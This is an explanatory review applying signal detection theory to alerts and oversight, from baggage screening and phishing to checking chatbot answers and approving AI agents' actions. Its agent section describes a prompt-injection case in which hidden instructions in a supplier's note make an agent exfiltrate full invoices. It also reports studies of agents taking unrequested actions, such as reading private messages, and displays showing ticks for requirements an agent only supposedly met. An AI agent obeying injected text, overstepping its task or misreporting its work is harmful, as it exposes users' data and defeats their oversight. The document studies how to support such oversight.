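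People who expect few targets may miss more of them because they want more evidence before they report one (a stricter criterion). They may also give up the search sooner, sometimes before they have looked at the target. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found signs of both. As targets became rarer, people's criterion became stricter and they took less time to decide that an image contained no target. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not change, and neither did the time they took to report a target.

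*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a task in which at most 30% of images had a target with one in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell images with targets from those without, was lower by only 0.13, which was not significant. These standard deviations measure differences between people, so the result does not mean that the criterion measure c rose by 1.80. Smaller experiments reported larger shifts, which suggests that the true average is lower. The analysis found no clear evidence that professionals were less prone to the effect than novices.

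*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most misses of rare targets to incomplete searches. This is compatible with a steady d′ because someone who looks at fewer objects also has fewer chances to mistake a harmless one for a weapon, so false alarms fall along with hits. Giving up early can therefore look partly like a stricter criterion, and c alone can't distinguish the two.

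Feedback makes the effect stronger. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the criterion shifted by almost one standard deviation more when people were told after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn from this feedback that there was nothing to find. Screeners seldom get such prompt feedback at work, so the problem may be smaller there than in laboratory experiments. Without feedback, people who sort items one at a time may even shift the other way, counting milder cases as faults when clear ones become rare.

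Most attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only mixing in short bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback, improved detection. It also raised false alarms, so it probably made people more suspicious instead of better at searching. Similarly, in a mammogram task that Caruso and colleagues describe, exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report one.

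An alert on a particular bag could correct the overly strict criterion, because flagged bags are more likely to contain a prohibited item. Suppose 1% of bags contain a prohibited item, and an aid flags 80% of those bags and 10% of harmless ones. About 7.5% of flagged bags contain a prohibited item, so the screener has reason to demand less evidence. The flag also gives the screener a reason to keep searching, especially if it frames the suspicious object.

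The alert system could make both problems worse for unflagged bags. Only 0.2% of these bags contain a prohibited item, so the screener has even more reason to set a strict criterion and stop searching early.

### Why good detectors still raise mostly false alerts

The share of alerts that are true depends on the base rate, p, as well as on the detector's hit rate, H, and false-alarm rate, FA:

Share of alerts that are true = (p × H) / [p × H + (1 − p) × FA]

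The table shows this formula's results for an excellent detector that flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events (d′ = 4.65).

| Share of events that are attacks | Share of alerts that are true | False alerts for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 84% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 101 |

On a network with a million events a day, 100 of them malicious, this detector raises 99 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. Catching every attack would add only one true alert. For half of the alerts to be true, the detector would have to flag no more than about one harmless event in 10,000.

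In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection systems, which watch networks for attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that researchers still don't clearly understand how low the false-alarm rate needs to be. Roden and Layman's *Cry Wolf* (2020) reports that false alerts often make up more than 95% of the alerts from these systems. Security papers sometimes call this share the "false alarm rate", but it differs from the share of harmless events that a detector flags. A detector that flags 1% of harmless events can still be wrong in 99% of its alerts.

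An analyst who dismisses nearly every alert may therefore be acting sensibly. Suppose the analyst has a d′ of 1.5 when judging flagged events, and 1% of alerts are true. If a missed attack were no more harmful than an unnecessary investigation, the best criterion would be about +3.1, and the analyst would act on only 1% of the true alerts. If a missed attack were 101 times as harmful, the best criterion would be 0, and the analyst would act on 77% of the true alerts and about 2,270 false ones a day.

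### Heeding alerts and trusting silence

In 2001, Meyer distinguished compliance, acting on an aid's alerts, from reliance, assuming nothing is wrong when it gives no alert. In the contingent criterion model, compliance depends on the criterion the reviewer uses after an alert, and reliance depends on the criterion they use when there is none.

False alerts give reviewers a reason to comply less with alerts, and missed faults give them a reason to rely less on the absence of an alert. Lowering the aid's threshold produces fewer missed faults but more false alerts. Suppose an aid has a d′ of 1.68 and 10% of items are faulty. If the threshold is low enough to flag 95% of faults, only 18% of alerts are true, but an unflagged item has just a 1% chance of being faulty. If the threshold is high enough that the aid flags only 51% of faults, 53% of alerts are true, but an unflagged item has a 5%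 chance of being faulty. A reviewer who understood this would heed alerts less at the low threshold and be more willing to trust unflagged items.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an automated aid. An aid that missed faults appeared to reduce only reliance, whereas one that raised false alerts reduced both compliance and reliance, and harmed overall performance more. The students may have concluded from the false alerts that the aid was generally unreliable, and so stopped trusting it even when it gave no alert.

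Researchers usually measure compliance as the share of alerts that a person confirms, and reliance as the share of unflagged items that the person accepts. Neither measures trust alone, because a person who never saw the aid's verdicts would still agree with many of them, and a skilled person would agree with a good aid more often than an unskilled person would.

### Baggage screening with an automated aid

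Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, tested 30 certified airport screeners and 30 students on X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun or knife. Half of each group had an automated aid and could switch at any time between no help, a red frame around the whole bag to show it might contain a threat, and a red frame around the suspicious object. Because participants chose the type of cue themselves, the experiment can't show whether it is better to mark the object or only the bag.

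The aid was right 75% of the time. It never missed a threat, but it sometimes raised a false alert or framed the wrong object. Participants knew only that it might sometimes fail. The hit and false-alarm rates in the table are approximate because they are calculated from each group's average d′ and c.

| | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Threats correctly located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
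| Screeners without the aid | 2.29 | 0.43 | 76% | 6% | 74% |
| Screeners with the aid | 2.33 | 0.17 | 84% | 9% | 78% |
| Students without the aid | 1.15 | 0.63 | 48% | 11% | 42% |
| Students with the aid | 1.49 | 0.30 | 67% | 15% | 57% |

The aid made both groups more willing to report a threat. It had almost no other effect on the screeners, although an experiment with 15 people in each condition could easily have missed a gain of 0.2 in d′. The students also became better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones. They correctly located more of the threats, so most of their extra hits weren't just guesses that the bag contained something, though some students may have clicked on whatever the frame surrounded.

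These values of d′ probably understate the benefit. Sterchi and colleagues found that d′ tends to fall when people become more suspicious of X-ray images. With their correction for unequal curves, the averages imply a gain of about 0.16 for screeners and 0.49 for students.

The aid never missed a threat, but nobody had told the participants this. Both groups could have gained much more from the aid by clearing every bag it didn't flag. If they had done so and judged flagged bags exactly as they would without the aid, d′ would have risen to about 1.85 for students and 2.9 for screeners, assuming that half of the aid's failures were false alerts and half were misplaced frames.

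Screeners reported a threat in 76% of the bags the aid flagged, compared with 58% for students. They cleared 96% of unflagged bags, compared with 88% for students. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that experience had helped the screeners judge how reliable the aid was. A simpler explanation is that the screeners were better at finding weapons. On the same assumption about the aid's failures, screeners who never saw its alerts would have agreed with about 62% of them, and students with about 41%. The alerts raised compliance by roughly 14 points among screeners and 17 among students, so there is little sign that screeners followed them more than students did. Reliance barely changed in either group.

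An aid that raises many false alerts can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling real threats from harmless items. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to judge 240 bags, half of them with an aid. Participants used the mouse to uncover a small part of the image at a time, so the researchers could measure how much of each bag they searched. In every 60 bags, 30 of which contained a gun or knife, the aid raised 8 false alerts and missed one threat. Participants saw whether the aid had raised an alert before the image appeared.

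People were more willing to report a threat with the aid (their average criterion fell from −0.10 to −0.20), but their sensitivity did not change significantly. The published accuracy figures imply that they found about 90% of the threats either way, while their false-alarm rate rose from 13% to 17%, so if anything they discriminated slightly worse with the aid. If they had used it ideally, and its errors were independent of theirs, they would have found about 94% of the threats, with a false-alarm rate of about 7%.

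With the aid, participants also searched less of each harmless bag before clearing it. This saves time as long as the aid rarely misses a threat. But each person judged 120 bags with the aid, and only two contained a threat it had missed, which is too few to show how often people would overlook such threats.

Time pressure affected people far more than the aid did. Participants who had ten seconds per bag had a sensitivity of 2.81, and those who had five had 1.96. Those with less time also reported fewer threats, partly because failing to answer in time counted as clearing the bag. Frequent false alerts could therefore harm detection indirectly, because checking them leaves less time for everything else.

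In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task*, a more accurate aid did not solve the problem. Participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Their performance stayed similar across three experiments, although the researchers varied when the aid's result appeared, how common knives were, and other factors. It was closest to the performance expected under the coin-flip rule, in which the person settles every disagreement with the aid at random.

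Under that rule, the team's hit rate and false-alarm rate are halfway between the person's and the aid's. If a person finds 80% of knives with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the aid finds 93% with a false-alarm rate of 7%, the team finds 86.5% with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. The person would do better to copy the aid. People may have used the aid less well than in the dot experiments because someone who can't find a knife can't easily tell whether the aid was wrong or they missed the knife.

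### Analysts who sort true alerts from false ones

Security analysts often see only the events that a detector has flagged, and must tell the true alerts from the false ones. Roden and Layman tested how the share of false alerts affects this judgement. They asked 51 people to sort 50 alerts about "impossible travel". A system raises these alerts when someone logs in from two places that are too far apart to travel between in the time between the logins. Logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart may mean a stolen password. Logins from London and Miami may be harmless if one comes from a phone that connects through its home network.

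Participants had a guide to the warning signs, and it told them that few, many or all of the alerts might be false. Half of the alerts were false for 25 of the participants, and 86% were false for the other 26. The two groups were right almost equally often, about 75% and 76% of the time.

Equal accuracy doesn't mean the groups performed equally well, because dismissing every alert would have been right 50% of the time in the first group and 86% in the second. If both groups had a d′ of 1.35 and a neutral criterion, both would have been right about 75% of the time, but the second could have reached about 88% with a stricter criterion. The accuracy figures are therefore no evidence that people adjusted well to the large share of false alerts. But people may have thought missing an attack was worse than escalating a harmless alert, which would justify a less strict criterion.

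The participants took about 19 seconds per alert. At that pace, the 10,098 daily alerts in the network example would take more than 52 hours of work, so an employer would need about seven people just to read them.

Few experiments measure how well analysts tell real alerts from false ones at different false-alert rates. Roden and Layman point out that security professionals are hard to recruit because their work is sensitive, and that ordinary participants can't quickly learn to use real monitoring systems. Their simplified alerts avoid the second problem, but a few misled participants. For example, some harmless trips within Europe had travel times so close to impossible that participants tended to report them.

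### Recognising a phishing email and acting on it

A phishing email impersonates a trustworthy sender to steal information or install harmful software. The recipient may have to judge it without any alert. Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, compared people's ability to recognise phishing with what they would do about the email. Participants read a short cartoon about phishing and then checked the inbox of a fictional office worker. For each email, they decided whether it was phishing, what to do about it (such as clicking its link), or both.

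Half of the 38 emails were phishing. According to Design World, participants identified just over half of these, but avoided clicking three quarters of the phishing links. People can therefore avoid some attacks that they haven't recognised. But they may do so through general caution, which would also make them avoid genuine links. If people had a d′ of 1 in both tasks, those who caught 52% of phishing emails would also wrongly suspect 17% of genuine ones, and those who avoided 75% of phishing links would also avoid 37% of genuine links.

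People who expected worse consequences from a mistake were less willing to treat emails as legitimate, as signal detection theory predicts. But telling some participants how common phishing was in the test made no clear difference. In theory, this notice should have made people more suspicious if they had assumed phishing was rare. However, all of them knew the task was about phishing and had just read the cartoon, so they may already have been suspicious.

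People can become very suspicious in such a task. In *Better Beware*, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019) describe an email that asked participants to answer that it was not phishing, which was meant to check that they were paying attention. So many participants called it phishing that the researchers had to drop the check.

People who recognise phishing well in a test aren't necessarily safer at home. Canfield, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Replication*, repeated the task with 98 people who had agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers. They detected phishing about as well as the earlier participants, but their scores did not predict whether their computers had encountered malicious files or websites. *Better Beware* reports that people were less likely to have malicious files if their confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones. These people may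 have been better at knowing when to check before clicking. On average, though, participants were overconfident about phishing emails, and their confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right.

Spear-phishing emails, which attackers tailor to a particular recipient, are especially hard to spot. In a simulated inbox, people judged only 40% of them correctly. Their faulty curve was closer to the sound curve than the one for ordinary phishing, but it was no wider. So the equal-width assumption behind d′ seems safer for phishing emails than for X-ray images of bags.

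### Does training against phishing sharpen judgement?

Training can reduce clicks on phishing emails by making people wary of all email. Martin (2019), in *Phishing in Dark Waters*, noted that no earlier research had separated the effects of such training on sensitivity and response bias. In a test at the Texas Department of Transportation, informational training made staff less susceptible to phishing, but training that appealed to fear did not. The informational training affected sensitivity and response bias differently. The study was quasi-experimental, so it is less certain that the training caused the changes.

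Knowing more about cybersecurity may not make people better at telling phishing from genuine emails. In *The Geometry of Suspicion*, people who scored higher on cybersecurity knowledge caught more phishing emails, but their d′ (ability to tell the two kinds apart) was not significantly higher. Participants had broadly similar d′ but very different criteria (how readily they called an email phishing). This suggests the more knowledgeable participants were mainly more suspicious, although a larger sample might also show a difference in d′.

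Canfield and colleagues cite an analysis of 30 studies on lie detection, in which training worked best when it taught people what to look for in the content of a statement. Feedback on whether their answers were right had little or no effect. Canfield and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people which signs matter and telling them whether they are using those signs correctly.

Even so, changing people's criterion may sometimes be more valuable than improving their discrimination. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, conclude that reducing response bias would bring a greater net benefit against phishing than raising sensitivity. Suppose someone with a sensitivity (d′) of 1 and a criterion (c) of +0.8 receives 1,000 emails, 10 of which are phishing, and that falling for one is 99 times as harmful as rejecting a genuine email. Lowering c to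 the best value, 0, would reduce the total harm by 14%. Raising d′ by 0.2, about as much as payment for correct answers did in the misinformation experiments, would reduce it by 8%.

At the new criterion, the person would reject 31% of genuine emails, so the employer would need to be sure that phishing is that harmful. If phishing were only 20 times as harmful as rejecting a genuine email, the best c would be +1.6, and making the person warier would do more harm than good.

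## Do flags, scores and disclaimers help people check AI outputs?

People who check AI outputs often get alerts that don't explain what might be wrong, such as a disclaimer under a chatbot's answer, a confidence score beside it, or a request to approve the next action of an agent (an AI system that acts through other software, for example by sending emails or deleting files). In several experiments on these alerts, researchers reported how often people accepted wrong and right answers, so we can calculate d′ and c even where the researchers did not.

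### Recommendations and the evidence people require

Benk and Miller ran one of the few experiments on AI assistance that measured both d′ and c. They showed 290 UK participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme connected some of the words. Some themes were real, while others only seemed to fit because of a few misleading words. GPT-4's advice on each puzzle, generated in advance, was right 70% of the time. Participants judged ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

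| What participants saw | Change in criterion compared with no AI help |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation and a tool for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Benk and Miller treat a real theme as the signal, so a lower criterion means people needed less evidence to accept a theme as real. If the signal is instead the impostor, as the fault to be caught, the signs reverse, which means the recommendations made people less suspicious. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed it.

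However, the shift may have made people more accurate. The model estimated a criterion of +1.16 for people without AI help, meaning they were very reluctant to accept themes. With a d′ of 1, they would accept only 25% of real themes and 5% of impostors. The largest shift in the table would raise these figures to 37% and 9%. If real themes and impostors were equally common, accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%.

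It is also impossible to tell from a single average criterion whether people used the advice well. Under the contingent criterion model, people making the best use of advice shift their criterion in one direction after an endorsement and in the other after a rejection, so the shifts partly cancel out in the average. Advice that is right 70% of the time has a d′ of about 1.05 if it is equally accurate for real themes and impostors, so a person with a d′ of 1 could reach about 1.3 by using it perfectly.

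The experiment could have missed part of such a gain. The standard error for differences in c was 0.06, and the formulas for the two measures make chance errors in d′ about twice as large, so the 95% margin of error for a difference in d′ was probably about ±0.24. People in every group became better at telling real themes from impostors between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, and those who explored the evidence without a recommendation improved most. They also took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

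Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices, because people who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but their criterion didn't differ. That doesn't quite follow, because showing equal susceptibility would require comparing the size of the shift between people with more and less knowledge. All the participants were also members of the public, not professionals. The advice was about the answer to the puzzle, and an alert that an answer may be wrong could have the opposite effect on suspicion.

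### Warning people that a chatbot makes mistakes

A general warning that answers may be wrong seems to have improved people's judgement in one experiment. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers by GPT-3.5. Six answers were genuine, six contained minor fabrications and six contained major ones. In one example, the sun seen from space was white in the genuine answer, pale violet in the minor fabrication and neon green in the major one. Half of the participants saw a warning with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

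| Answers | Called accurate, no warning | Called accurate, warning | Called inaccurate, no warning | Called inaccurate, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 72% | 72% | 9% | 8% |
| Minor fabrications | 50% | 46% | 25% | 32% |
| Major fabrications | 27% | 23% | 48% | 57% |

People were unsure about the rest. If only "inaccurate" counts as a rejection, d′ rose from 0.70 to 0.93 for minor fabrications and from 1.32 to 1.59 for major ones. People were no more likely to reject genuine answers. The criterion fell slightly, from 1.01 to 0.94 for minor fabrications and from 0.70 to 0.61 for major ones, but only because it is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which had moved. If "unsure" also counts as a rejection, the gains in d′ shrink to 0.10 for minor fabrications and 0.13 for major ones.

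Suspicion alone can't easily explain these results. If people had caught the extra inaccurate answers only by being more suspicious, the share of genuine answers they called inaccurate would have risen from 9% to about 12 or 13%. The results fit DeCarlo's model of lapses in attention better, so the warning may have led people to read more carefully. In Clayton and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a general warning about fake news made people doubt true headlines at least as much as false ones.

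The fabrications may have been unusually easy to spot once people looked. Nahar and colleagues produced them by asking GPT-3.5 to play a game in which it embellished a genuine answer, and some contained phrases about closely guarded secrets that gave them away. Mistakes a model makes unprompted may read just like the rest of its answer. Also, two thirds of the answers were false, and each person saw the warning only 18 times, whereas chatbot users see the same disclaimer for months.

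A second experiment found that a disclaimer's effect depended on the task. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. They earned a bonus for correct answers. Some saw plain advice, and others saw it with one of three changes:

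- The disclaimer reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem.
- Red and pink highlighting marked words that the model had been unsure about.
- Implicit advice argued for an answer without stating it, so that people had to work it out.

The table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jars, advice counts as right if following it would have improved the estimate, and as accepted if the person moved their estimate more than halfway towards it. Rejecting wrong advice is a hit, and rejecting right advice is a false alarm.

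| Task and advice | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, plain | 56% | 66% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Logic, disclaimer | 44% | 71% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Logic, highlighting | 38% | 52% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Logic, implicit | 37% | 58% | 0.53 | −0.06 |
| Jars, plain | 61% | 80% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Jars, disclaimer | 53% | 74% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Jars, highlighting | 58% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.52 |
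| Jars, implicit | 45% | 45% | 0.00 | −0.13 |

On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer accepted wrong advice less often and right advice more often, so their judgement improved. On the jars, they accepted both less often and d′ didn't change, so they only became more suspicious. This difference would make sense if the disclaimer prompts people to check the advice, because a careful reader can find a flaw in a logical argument but can't see the beans in the middle of a jar.

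The gain on the logic questions is uncertain, though. Each group made fewer than 200 judgements of advice, on only two questions, so the margin of error for the difference in d′ is at least ±0.5. Bo and colleagues found a significant improvement with a different measure, the share of right advice people accept divided by the share of wrong advice they accept. But that ratio also rises when people become more suspicious without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. For example, someone with a d′ of 0.5 who accepts 90% of right advice will accept 78% of wrong advice, a ratio of 1.15. If their d′ stays the same but they accept only 50% of right advice, they will accept 31% of wrong advice, and the ratio rises to 1.6.

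### Showing where the model is uncertain

In theory, highlighting and scores should work better than a disclaimer because they differ from one answer to another. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting mostly made people reject more advice on the logic questions: c fell by 0.41, while d′ rose by only 0.10, well within the margin of error. On the jar task, highlighting had little effect on c or d′.

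Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of displaying uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a score for each step in the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty display.

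| Display | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 83% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| One score for the answer | 55% | 77% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| A score for each step | 52% | 82% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Highlighted words | 57% | 89% | 1.02 | 0.69 |

Highlighting made people more trusting here, the opposite of its effect on the logic questions. With highlighting, people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, and the overall increase in agreement was statistically significant. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The lower d′ with a single score could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the score helped.

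Readers of the medical answers may have taken unhighlighted words as safe, just as some readers assumed that fact-checkers had verified unlabeled headlines. The people who answered logic questions had already chosen their own answers, so any doubt about the advice gave them a reason to keep those answers. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

The displays may also have given readers very little information. The highlighting in both experiments was based on the probability the model assigned to each word as it wrote. Bo and colleagues point out that this measures uncertainty about the word, not about its meaning. A model may split the probability between "large" and "big" when either would state the same fact, or assign a high probability to a wrong dose. The single scores came from asking the model how confident it was, and models often report high confidence when they are wrong.

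Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately didn't select answers with accurate scores, because they wanted to reflect current practice. They balanced the eight questions by whether the answer was right and by how uncertain it looked. If they balanced the two independently, answers with high uncertainty scores were no more likely to be wrong. Their experiment is therefore a fair test of the displays that companies could easily add today, but it can't show how people would use a score that separated right answers from wrong ones.

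A detailed display can also lead people to check less. People who saw a score for each reasoning step clicked on links for 32% of questions and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% among people who saw no scores. One participant said the tool had already summarised all the key information. Accuracy hardly differed between the two groups, so checking less did little harm on these questions, perhaps because the checks were not very effective. Another participant reported searching carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right.

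Flags might work better if they pointed to something readers could check, such as a contradiction between two sentences, rather than the model's uncertainty about a word. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The researchers suggest using software to find and highlight such inconsistencies.

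### Losing right answers along with wrong ones

Measures that reduce over-reliance on AI often reduce reliance on correct answers too. Highlighting lowered acceptance of wrong advice on the logic questions by 18 percentage points and of right advice by 14. Implicit advice on the jars lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points and of right advice by 35, apparently because many people skipped the last calculation. The clearest exceptions are the disclaimer on the logic questions and the warning about fabricated answers, which suggests that a simple reminder can help when the reader is able to check and has time to.

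Rejecting right answers becomes a bigger problem as AI systems become more accurate. About half of the advice in these experiments was wrong. If only 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong and people responded to highlighting in the same way, they would accept 9 fewer wrong answers but reject 133 more right ones. People would probably adjust somewhat to the better advice, but Bo and colleagues' participants had no chance to do so because each saw only four pieces of advice.

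People can't rely on their confidence to tell when they have chosen badly. Across all versions of the logic task, participants' confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones. The disclaimer did best, in that participants who saw it and followed the advice gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right. But Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep working in the long term, because people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary.

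### Approving what an agent does

When an AI system acts on someone's behalf, the usual safeguard is a prompt asking the person to approve or refuse the next action. The prompt can omit the evidence the person needs to decide. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that it breaks their rule.

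Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested four prompts on such cases. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each prompt, each judged six unsafe and six harmless actions. The values of d′ and c below come from each group's combined decisions.

| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
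| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| Description with exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| Details, the user's rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 s |

People who saw the fullest prompts caught far more unsafe actions than people who saw the short description. They were probably better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones, as well as more suspicious. But the 95% confidence interval for the gain in d′, which measures that ability, runs from about 0 to 1, even if every decision is treated as independent. Needless refusals rose from 10 to 17 out of 120, which could also be chance. The experiment is too small to show how much of the improvement came from better judgment and how much from greater suspicion.

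Hossain and colleagues were most interested in the last two rows, because those prompts contained identical facts. The last prompt quoted the user's rule, stated that the file came from the full invoices and would go to the auditor, and left the reviewer to judge whether this broke the rule. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with this prompt than with the other, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either prompt.

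Half of the actions in the experiment were unsafe. If only 10 of 1,000 actions were unsafe, people who behaved like these participants would stop about 3 more unsafe actions with the fullest prompt than with the shortest, but they would also refuse 58 more harmless ones.

A filter can reduce the number of prompts by letting low-risk actions through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this approach with two others. In a simulated day, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent that attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

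One group had to approve every action. They blocked 60% of the unrequested actions and refused 6% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.66. For another group, a language model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user. The corresponding rates were 54% and 3%, for a d′ of 1.96 and a c of 0.88. The filter spared each person eight prompts without clearly changing how well the team told unrequested actions from necessary ones.

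The filter was much better than its users' decisions suggest. It sent users all seven unrequested actions and only three necessary ones for approval, so someone who refused every request would have blocked all the unrequested actions. An ideal user would have become more suspicious, because 70% of the prompts now concerned an unrequested action, compared with 39% when every action needed approval. But people approved 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the 40% in the group asked about every action. The prompts looked the same in both groups, so users had little reason to realise that the filter had flagged these actions as suspicious.

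The third group first wrote their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule told the agent to go ahead, to ask first, or never to do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and approved 67% of the unrequested actions that the agent asked about. Overall, they blocked only 40% of unrequested actions. Writing the rules may have made them feel that the agent was already under control. But people who chose "never" for some actions were also no longer asked about the cases they were most likely to refuse, which could have raised the approval rate. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to this group, so assignment to groups was not fully random.

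Some people in this experiment may have approved an action because they didn't consider it a fault. When every action needed approval, 88% of people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Many users would welcome that call. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were too risky to run automatically (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). As with unfair outputs, the counts of hits and false alarms depend on the standard used to define a fault.

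### Too many prompts

A study session lasts minutes, but people who work with agents may see hundreds of approval prompts a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that sending a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than sending five, because routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one needs. A tired reviewer may both look less carefully and demand more evidence before refusing.

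Some users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents' access to files, and 80 of them involved actions that the agent's software had approved automatically. Some users had chosen a setting that allows everything. In effect, their criterion for calling an action faulty is infinitely strict, so they catch no faults however good their judgement is. Another 31 reports involved prompts that displayed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. These counts cover only reported problems, so we can't tell from them how often approval fails.

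Software that learns from past approvals could make this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a system stops asking because a tired user kept approving, the user's tendency to approve too readily will become permanent.

Warnings may work better when people can check them easily. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested how 303 people responded to agents that an attacker had turned against them, in nine scenarios from everyday life and work. They conclude that effective warnings should interrupt the user's work and take little effort to verify. Frequent interruptions would bring back fatigue, so this advice suits warnings that are rare and fairly accurate.

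Better displays of an agent's past actions can raise users' confidence without improving their judgement. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display made users more confident, especially when they were wrong. It showed green ticks beside requirements the agent had supposedly met, and the researchers suspect that incorrect ticks may have reassured people. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), the method of supervision affected how often users encountered an agent's problematic actions more than how well they could correct them. Preventing bad actions from reaching users may be valuable, but it doesn't make users better at judging what the agent does.

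### Which steps of oversight an alert can improve

Why an alert fails depends on what the reviewer finds difficult. The framework by Gaube and colleagues combines the three questions about cues mentioned earlier with two conditions for acting on a problem. The effects on d′ and c below follow from signal detection theory, not from the framework.

**Availability.** The cues Gaube and colleagues describe include unusual patterns in a system's outputs, broken rules and valid confidence estimates. Alerts can reveal a cue that would otherwise stay hidden in a log, which can raise d′. The invoice prompts, for example, showed where the file had come from.

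Highlighting and ranking can help the reviewer notice a cue, which should also raise d′ if that cue is the one that matters.

An alert may affect both how well reviewers tell good outputs from bad (d′) and how readily they call an output bad (c) when they judge how strongly it points to a fault and whether to act on it. Gaube and colleagues recommend clear standards and feedback on past cases, which could also teach reviewers what a given confidence score means. The filter in Yan's experiment supplied a good cue, but users apparently didn't treat a prompt as evidence of a fault.

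Reviewers need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene. An alert doesn't give a junior employee the authority to stop a system. If reviewers recognise faults but are afraid to report them, their decisions will look like those of people who require too much evidence before reporting a fault, and more alerts won't help much.

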